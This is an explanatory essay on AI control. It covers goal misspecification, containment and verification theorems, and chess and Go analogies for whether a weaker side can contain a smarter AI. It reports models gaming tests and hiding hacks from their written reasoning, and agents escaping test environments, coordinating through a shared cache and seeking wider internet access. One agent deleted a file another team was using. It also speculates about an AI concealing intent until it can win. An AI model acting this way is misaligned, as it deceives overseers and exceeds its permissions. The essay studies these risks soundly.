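A robot that needs a separate rule for blue vases seems stupid. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that many scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on a similar contradiction. The nanny in the title is an AI meant to make people happy, which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. It is clever enough that nobody can stop it, yet it apparently can't see that its makers didn't want this. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier made the same objection to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys.

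Loosemore adds that any intelligent system would know that its reasoning could go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short. If its makers protested that the dopamine drip was a mistake, it should take their protest as evidence of an error, so the scenario works only if the system replies "I don't care."

Yudkowsky's answer, which Loosemore quotes, is that people wrongly imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads the AI's code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. The code itself determines how the system chooses. The smiley-making AI might know that a molecular smiley is not a happy person, and that its makers wanted happy people. But if its scoring rule counts smileys, that knowledge doesn't change the score.

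I think this also answers the point about fallibility. The AI can doubt its beliefs about how to make smileys, but the scoring rule is not a belief, so learning that the makers meant something else doesn't show the AI that the rule is false. People are in a similar position. Soares points out that natural selection shaped human brains for genetic fitness alone, yet people use birth control. Someone who learns what their sex drive evolved for does not usually feel obliged to have more children.

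The makers could tell the system to check with them before acting. Yudkowsky thought this was a good idea, but warned that a system trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, since a system that is supposed to ask before acting should ask before it rewires anyone. His objection holds if asking is a fixed step before any action, but not if the programmers' approval is just one more thing to maximise.

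Loosemore has a stronger argument about how such systems would be built. He wrote that nobody had made a general intelligence with a separate, explicit goal statement, whereas about seven billion people are guided by many weak constraints that take context into account. Language models are arguably more like people in this respect. Thorstad asked an older model, GPT-4o, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

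This is good evidence that developers don't have to write every exception by hand. It is much weaker evidence about how a system would act, since a model can give the right answer to a question about cheating and still cheat.

### What current models do when cheating is forbidden

"Reward hacking" means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

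*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions could stop models from cheating. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, the cheating rate was 33.0 percent, counting cases where models searched the internet for published solutions. The harshest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It lowered the rate to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure that ran the test.

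That shift looks a lot like the nearest unblocked strategy. But the prompt got rid of about three quarters of the cheating, more than the story of the happiness maximiser might suggest. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, has since built a set of coding tasks with planted exploits to measure whether prompts also prevent kinds of cheating that their writers didn't anticipate.

Google found a related problem in a small experimental training run, which it described in October 2026 alongside Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. It had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full safety report. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent, but features of solutions associated with reward hacking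 became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate.

Training may have found the way around the penalty without the model planning to hide anything, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts scored better. This is just as much of a problem for an overseer, because the written reasoning looked cleaner while the behaviour got worse. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

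Models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures this rate averaged over 25 scenarios, in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

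GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, so greater capability doesn't have to mean more cheating. Developers seem able to remove most of the kinds of cheating that testers look for. But the tracker can only count cheating that somebody recognises. If a far more capable system cheated in a way that relied on facts the testers didn't know, they might record the result as an honest success. The system might also be able to tell when it was being tested, and behave well until the tests were over.

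Catching one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated, apparently because seeing it showed them what they could try.

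These cases mostly involve shortcuts to the task at hand, which are quite different from resisting shutdown or gathering resources. An incident that researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated in August 2026 comes closer. OpenAI had unintentionally given a large group of agents some tasks that could not be solved legitimately. More than 1,200 of them used a shared software cache as a message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group in general.

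Nobody had told the agents to improve their internet access, so this is evidence that useful subgoals can emerge as Omohundro expected. It does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that they would have kept seeking it after the tests. A far more capable system could be dangerous without either tendency, if taking control were a good way to finish its task.

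## Has mathematics shown that containment is impossible?

Since tests can miss bad behaviour, it would be better to have a program that reads an AI's code and works out in advance whether the AI will ever do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no program can do this for every possible AI. Two of them worked at a Max Planck institute, and the Max Planck Society stated the popular reading of their result in the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The proof is sound, but that title goes well beyond it.

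### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It can be very hard to tell whether a program will finish or run forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproved, is that no such number exists. Certifying that the program never opens the safe would therefore prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program on every even number up to about two million and the safe stayed shut, but that doesn't settle whether the program would open it at a larger number.

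The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. In modern terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has written a program, Halt, that always gives the right answer.
2. A programmer can then use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
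3. Now run Contrary on its own code. If Halt's answer is that Contrary will stop, it runs forever. If Halt's answer is that it will run forever, it stops.
4. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every case. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, a program that only prints one line obviously halts.

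In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting exactly one password. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting lines.

### The HaltHarm proof

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program called Harm, which decides whether an AI's program R would harm people if given the state of the world D as input. A second program, Control, blocks R if the answer is yes and lets it run otherwise. They show that Harm cannot exist.

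1. Suppose Harm is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people.
3. Running T in isolation hurts nobody. So HaltHarm harms people if T halts, and otherwise never gets as far as HarmHumans.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

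None of these steps involves intelligence. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which states that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. In support, they quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. They also argue that a system simple enough for today's verification methods could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

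The proof defines "containable" more strictly than everyday usage does. A control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Sealing the machine in a vault and never switching it on would not count as containment, because that would block its harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't address whether a wall could hold the machine.

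### One procedure for all programs, or a proof about one program?

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts the mathematics but points out that engineers need to judge only the program they are building, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but individual statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Likewise, engineers have proved that particular operating systems do what their designers specified.

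CSER also rejects Assumption 2, arguing that makers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines and write its code to be easier to check. A person with a pencil could carry out any program, but people choose procedures for reasons, and very few of the procedures they choose look like HaltHarm. CSER concedes that complex systems may still be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

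Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox developed a formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, moral or contained, and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to settle whether a machine has one. This mostly affects a further claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because that claim rests on Rice's theorem. The HaltHarm proof uses the halting problem directly and doesn't need Rice's theorem.

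Today's AI agents write and run code, which brings them fairly close to Assumption 2. But their makers chose to allow this, and could put a checker between the agent and the computer. Pérez-Acle analyses this arrangement and finds that a checker can eventually catch any forbidden action by watching a program, but can't confirm that every safe program is safe, however long it watches. He proves that no checker that bases its verdicts on finite evidence can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

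A checker can still approve only safe programs if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. The Linux kernel has a verifier of this kind, which accepts an extension program only if it can prove the program safe. It would reject HaltHarm without working out whether T halts.

The drawback of this policy is that it refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one that any sound checker must refuse. The program searches for proof of its own approval and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound checker therefore never approves it, so it never opens the safe and is a safe program. Refusing that program loses nothing useful. A more serious worry is that many useful programs might be too complicated to prove safe, and the theorems don't show how many. In a small test, cautious methods settled the safety of 98.2 percent of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions and were never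 wrong, but an advanced AI is much longer than that.

### Building systems that always stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the argument to recommend a way of designing AI. They would build systems only from a few components and operations proven to have the desired property, rather than build an AI first and then try to verify it. Engineers can construct infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

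An ordinary neural network always finishes its computation because it has a finite number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic. In principle, its makers could therefore test it on every possible input. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so even 300-bit inputs would require more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge function" checks each input together with the network's output, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. Every answer then passes the judge, though the system runs more slowly and sometimes gives a useless answer.

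This guarantee can fail when developers run the network in a loop, as they do to turn a language model into an agent. The loop might never end, so the judge might never receive a final output to examine. Even if it does end, a judge that examines one output at a time does not assess the combined effect of a long series of outputs. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

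Forcing a system to halt makes its alignment decidable, but the system can still be misaligned, because it can do something terrible and then promptly halt. The proposal also assumes that somebody can write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. The programmers of Arbital's happiness maximiser had no such function and kept adding penalties for new drugs.

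Every real computer has finite memory, so all these questions are decidable in principle, but that helps less than one might hope. Pérez-Acle proved that if programs have a time limit, a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the limit. His proof uses a version of Contrary that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. In his simulations, all seven checkers that took less than the full time were wrong about the program written to defeat them, at every time limit he tried.

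Running the program in a sandbox for the whole period is the sure way to get the right answer. This works when the question is whether a program will open a safe, but less well for an AI that would do harm through people and markets, because no sandbox includes them.

### When the system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends these results to systems that modify themselves. Suppose engineers have proved that a system is safe today. He asks whether an algorithm could tell in advance if the system will still be safe after its next change.

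He represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns each program x into its successor, Φ(x). Preserving safety through this change is then a property of x's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has this property.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues along similar lines. He grants that people can in principle check any one finite system exhaustively. But a self-modifying system might turn into any of infinitely many others, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can certify a property across all finite structures.

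He concludes that a system can keep an automatic safety certificate only once its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is narrow and no longer general. This is an unusual sense of "narrow", since it would include a model that had mastered every subject but had stopped learning.

This conclusion is also weaker because the theorem applies only if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system that used a method of self-modification that keeps every safe program safe could go on changing and stay certified. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but he considers that limit a loss of generality.

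The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a less restrictive design in 2003. His "Gödel machine" may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the change raises its expected utility. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved that no automatic gate for proposed updates can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such gate, someone can construct an update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. A gate that demands a proof, as the Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

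A self-modifying system can therefore keep a guarantee if it gives up some improvements. Vinge's objection about competition applies here, because a rival developer who skipped the proofs might progress faster.

### Supervisors for the supervisors

If no simple checker can certify a general AI, its makers might have a second AI supervise it, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that however many supervisors they add, the last one is still uncertified. A supervisor weaker than the system it monitors detects only part of that system's behaviour, and the system can go wrong in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to represent everything the system might do is itself a general AI, and if it also modifies itself, nobody can certify that it will keep supervising correctly.

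*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) has a shorter argument for a similar conclusion. Any collection of checking programs, plus a program that coordinates them, amounts to one larger program, and the halting problem applies to that program too. Both arguments concern certificates, so researchers still have to measure how often a chain of AI supervisors catches mistakes.

Gumbau Mezquita also assumes that an adequate supervisor must be able to work out the system's behaviour for itself. In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) uses a similar premise to argue, without mathematics, that people cannot limit what a superintelligence can do because whoever does so must be at least as intelligent as it is. Rudnick acknowledges a difficulty with this premise. A parasitic fungus is less intelligent than an ant, yet it can take over the ant's muscles and make it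 clamp its jaws on a leaf high in a tree. Rudnick responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences, for which nobody can yet produce a counterexample, but the restricted premise assumes most of what the argument is meant to prove.

Proof checking gives a better reason to doubt both versions of the premise, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that a powerful AI should find the safety proof and that people should check it with a verifier they wrote themselves, perhaps a few hundred lines of code long. The verifier does not need to model the AI, and because it never rewrites itself, its makers need to check it only once. People would have to understand only the verifier and the specification, which is the exact statement of what the AI must not do. Tegmark and Omohundro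 expect big gains even from requirements that are easy to specify. But the proof would cover only the harms that somebody had thought to specify.

### Settling for a small error rate

Alfonseca and colleagues remark that people run billions of ordinary programs without any proof that, for example, a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war. They write that anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must, at best, accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

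That rate can only be an average. Moser and colleagues proved that even a gate that uses randomness, however low its average error rate, will have more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong on some updates.

A checker's average performance on ordinary programs can be excellent. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 64 steps missed two of the unsafe ones, and a test of 128 steps missed none. A checker rarely fails on programs that nobody wrote to defeat it, but it is certain to fail on programs written for that purpose. A superintelligence with a reason to get past its checker would be more like a program written to defeat it, particularly if it could study the checker first.

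Statistical gates already work on real self-improving agents. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested agents that revise their own prompts, tools and memory. When the agents kept every revision that scored better on a sample of tasks, 45.59 percent of those revisions were actually worse. A gate that requires stronger evidence cut this to 2.78 percent, and the agents also performed better in the end. The bad revisions made the agents worse at answering questions or writing code, which is reversible, unlike some of the mistakes a superintelligence might make.

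Small errors also accumulate. Gumbau Mezquita thinks current industry practice is closest to a cycle in which developers certify a system at 99.9 percent confidence, allow one change and certify it again. If each change independently had a 0.1 percent chance of introducing something dangerous, the chance that at least one of a thousand changes would do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that any filter that sorts changes into safe and unsafe by their appearance will eventually either let too many bad ones through or block too many good ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) proposes keeping the total risk below a chosen level by spreading a fixed error budget over all future changes, which leaves less and less for each successive change.

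Even a gate that makes no errors can measure the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues show how this could happen with an example agent that has to solve ten tasks under a time limit. At first it can solve all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that checks the score without error would pass every update, because each one raises the score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

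### The verdict

The theorems prove that no automatic procedure can examine every possible AI, always reach a verdict and never be wrong. Adding randomness or more layers of checking does not get around this limit. But the theorems do not prove that a superintelligence is impossible to contain. Its makers could refuse to run anything that lacks a proof of safety, or design the system from the start so that it has one. Neither requires solving the halting problem. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a human, as Moser and colleagues note, although people make mistakes too.

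Two questions remain open. One is whether a system restricted enough for people to prove it safe could still be capable enough to count as a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita think it couldn't, but their theorems don't prove it. The other is whether anyone can define harm precisely enough for such a proof to be worth having. No general theorem can tell us in advance whether a particular system will ever do something its checkers missed, which Gumbau Mezquita himself calls an empirical question.

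## Can a weaker side beat a smarter one?

Nobody can safely test whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, but games allow a small version of the test. Chess and Go programs have outplayed the best humans for years. People can take pieces away from such a program, or search for weaknesses in its play, and count how often the weaker side wins.

### Taking pieces away from Stockfish

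A much stronger chess player can make a game more interesting by starting with some pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who plays for fun, tried this against the engine Stockfish 14. titotal is rated about 1100 and Stockfish 3549, so by the Elo formula titotal should win a game with equal pieces about once in 1.3 million attempts.

When the chess engine Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Chess players value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30 percent lead. If both sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 to 18, a 50 percent lead. Each exchange also leaves the engine with fewer pieces for setting traps. So titotal's plan was to avoid terrible mistakes and swap pieces whenever possible.

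When Stockfish played without its two bishops, titotal lost, won, lost and won again. When it played without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get a first win, a success rate of roughly 2 percent. A rook is nominally worth one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game, so until then titotal was in effect facing equal forces. When Stockfish lacked only a knight, it won every game.

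The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought the details of the fight weren't worth discussing because the superior player would win anyway. According to titotal, the same reasoning would imply that Stockfish must beat an amateur even without its queen, which is false.

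An extra chess piece helps a skilled player more than a weak one. As a child, titotal often lost at chess to a father who played without a queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near the level of International Master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with far more resources, but how much these helped would depend on how well people understood what was going on.

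### An engine trained on human mistakes

Stockfish chooses its moves by assuming that its opponent will make the best replies. That is a poor way to play without a queen, because the best replies defeat almost any move it could make.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, and its developers have trained versions to play with pieces missing. One developer, Kolby McGowan, described the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread Kaufman started in December 2025. The engine plays at least 400,000 games with a piece missing against a program that imitates people, always as the same colour. Its network therefore learns expert play for one colour and human play for the other, so the engine can search for moves that people tend to answer badly.

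The search also has to allow for human error. An ordinary search plays out many possible continuations and, on the opponent's turns, concentrates on the replies that have worked best so far, so the longer it runs, the stronger the replies it plans for. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how this affects an engine playing without its queen. Against a fixed opponent, the engine won 23 percent of its games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 percent at 800, and only 25 percent at 20,000. At 20,000, it was planning for near-perfect replies and no longer favoured the tricks that work on a weaker player.

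Joshi's solution is to stop improving the imagined opponent. On its own turns, the engine searches as before. On the opponent's turns, it searches briefly to find which replies look attractive, then keeps sampling replies in those proportions, even if a longer search shows that some of them lose. With this change, the win rate rose from 37 percent at 100 positions to 58 percent at 800 and 82 percent at 20,000.

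An engine that plays this way sometimes chooses an objectively bad move. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains why with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but gains no advantage over an opponent who always picks rock. Always picking paper beats that opponent, until they notice and switch to scissors. Similarly, Leela may retreat a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, or head for pawn structures that few people have studied. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish the retreat, but people often don't.

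The smarter side, which has fewer pieces, can reverse titotal's plan by avoiding exchanges. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that this makes sense against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. A simpler game favors the side with more pieces, so the smarter side wants to keep the game complicated.

### How Leela has done against strong players

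Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to a version of the chess engine Leela that started without a knight, as McShane reported in *Man and machine* (2025). These were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Kaufman reports that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 to a version without a rook, and had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman had more time to think and also lost to the knightless engine. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes their unofficial match, played with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move, in which the engine had 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

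The best test so far at a slow pace took place in November 2025, when strong players faced the engine at a chess club in Jerusalem. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, they had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. In the 31 games that the engine started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It ran on a home computer, played at blitz speed and handled up to a dozen games at once. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, about a thousand points above titotal's. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 percent on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some players lost despite scoring above 90 percent.

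The rookless engine has done better at blitz. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Kaufman, who wrote the Jerusalem report, calculated that it played at a rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. He concluded that the slower pace gave the humans an advantage of about 600 rating points. Thinking time therefore helps the weaker side much as extra pieces do, but overseers may lack it. The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment could think a million times faster than the jailers.

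In early 2026 the developers of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead of it over 30 games, with the engine playing without its queen and the human without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games before anybody claimed the prize. Each player had three minutes per game, plus one second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won the prize with a score of 20–14. The next best result was a 25–32 loss.

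A blitz player now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even against Leela when it starts without its queen. An amateur rated about 1,300 points lower beat Stockfish nine times out of ten with the same advantage. These results are only loosely comparable because the games may have been played at different speeds. Joshi's figures are clearer evidence that modelling the opponent matters, because they compare two ways of searching against the same opponent.

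Leela still loses if its handicap is big enough. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life describes beating a version without bishops or knights after nine or so attempts. With only a queen and two rooks besides its pawns, the engine could not avoid every exchange. According to the post, the online records probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning regularly tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap. Many people also copy the engine's quick pace when they would do better to slow down.

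*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) estimated that each further point of material was worth about 70 rating points. Between two evenly matched players, a 70-point gain would raise one side's expected score to only about 60 percent, but an advantage of nine or twelve points of material can decide the game.

### Is a draw good enough?

People who want to contain an AI only have to stop it from winning, which in chess can be much easier than beating it. Xiong's rivals found they could often draw, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves when it was far behind. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three blitz games against the rookless engine in the thread about Nakamura's matches. In each, he locked the position with pawns, then moved a knight or his king back and forth until the game was drawn.

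A fortress in chess is a position that the stronger side cannot break into. McShane describes one from a game between two engines in April 2025. Stockfish rated its position as practically won, but Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Leela did not have to calculate each of Stockfish's attempts, because no square gave Stockfish a way in.

The chess fortress is the strongest example for the objection that people can block plans they cannot predict. But a fortress only has to keep out pieces whose possible moves are all known, and the rules end the game when the position keeps repeating. Containment of an AI would have to withstand actions that nobody has listed, for as long as the system runs.

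### Where the comparison with real conflict breaks down

In chess, a player missing a queen can replace it only by getting a pawn all the way across the board, and pieces never change sides. In a real conflict, the smarter side could earn money, invent weapons or persuade people to help it. titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side, so people would need a much bigger advantage than 30 percent more material.

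People might be able to beat an AI that is smarter than they are. If they caught it early, it could face all the world's armies while still relying on people for its electricity and computers. titotal writes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". People could also have help from a weaker AI they could control.

One reader objected to the assumption that people would catch the AI early, because greater intelligence helps in both hiding and noticing deception, and a superintelligence would have no reason to reveal a conflict before it was sure of winning. Chess cannot test this objection, because both players know from the start that they are opponents. The experiments show who might win an open fight between a smart side and a well-equipped one, but in the scenarios that worry Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the AI behaves well until it no longer needs people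 to supply its electricity.

Leela also played hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of people, and it was much weaker at a handicap before this training. No AI could rehearse a takeover of the real world that often. It might rehearse parts of one on a simulated person, such as persuading a particular guard. The usefulness of that would depend on the simulation's accuracy, and a person's behaviour under pressure is much harder to imitate than chess moves.

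### A bad Go player that beats a superhuman one

A weaker player can win without extra pieces if the stronger one has a blind spot. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for one in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

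A second program, the attacker, trained by playing KataGo over and over. It could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but could not look at the network's internal numbers. KataGo did not learn from these games.

The first successful attack worked only when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, the resulting attacker used a completely different method.

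This second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than any human player. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Searching more positions per move helped KataGo, but even at ten million, which can take over an hour per move, it lost 72 percent of 50 games.

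The attacker is a terrible Go player. *Human games*, a page of records from the project, shows that a novice on the research team, Tony Wang, won both of his games against it by wide margins. His colleague Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He even won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat practically anyone.

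KataGo beats top professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker, so no single scale of ability can account for these results. An Elo rating is a single number, and one based on the attacker's games against novices would give the attacker almost no chance against KataGo. A program can be far better overall and still lose to an opponent that has found its particular weakness.

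### Three attempts to fix the flaw

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences meant to fix a mistake that beginners can learn to avoid.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence, adding examples of the ring attack to its training. The version from December 2023 never lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, using only 8 percent as much computing power as the defence, it won 92 percent of its games with a slight variant of the same trick. This looks a lot like Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, because training had blocked the old attack but not a very similar one. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 percent of its games at a moderate search setting.

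For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker to beat the defender, then the defender to beat the new attacker, and continued for nine rounds. At moderate search settings, the defender could usually beat every attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker beat the last defender in up to 90 percent of games, after using 26 percent as much computing power in total. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games, although its win rate fell to 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as many positions.

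The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the network's design. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78 percent of its games to an adapted version of the ring attack.

All three defences made the attacks harder, but none stopped them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so a program trained on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually be safe. They also suggest building programs that keep learning while under attack. They tested KataGo only up to May 2024, so their results don't show whether the latest programs still have the flaw.

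### Who gets to practise on whom?

The attackers had some large advantages. KataGo was frozen, so a trick that worked once kept working. They could also play as many games as they liked, because losing did them no harm. Leela's developers gave their engine similar advantages over people by letting it practise against fixed imitations of human play. McGowan has suggested borrowing the search method used in the attack on KataGo.

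While a superintelligence was still in the laboratory, its makers could copy it, freeze the copy and test it thousands of times to find situations in which it makes mistakes. They would have much less of an advantage over a system that had escaped and could learn from each attempt to stop it. Unlike a player who loses a game of Go, they also might not get another chance if a shutdown failed.

Knowing about a flaw is not always enough to exploit it. Pelrine could use the ring trick against KataGo because the rules require KataGo to answer every move. An AI that could choose whether to engage might avoid situations in which people had beaten it before. Some flaws would also be dangerous for everyone, since the kind of mistake that harmlessly loses a Go game might cause harm if a system running a power grid made it.

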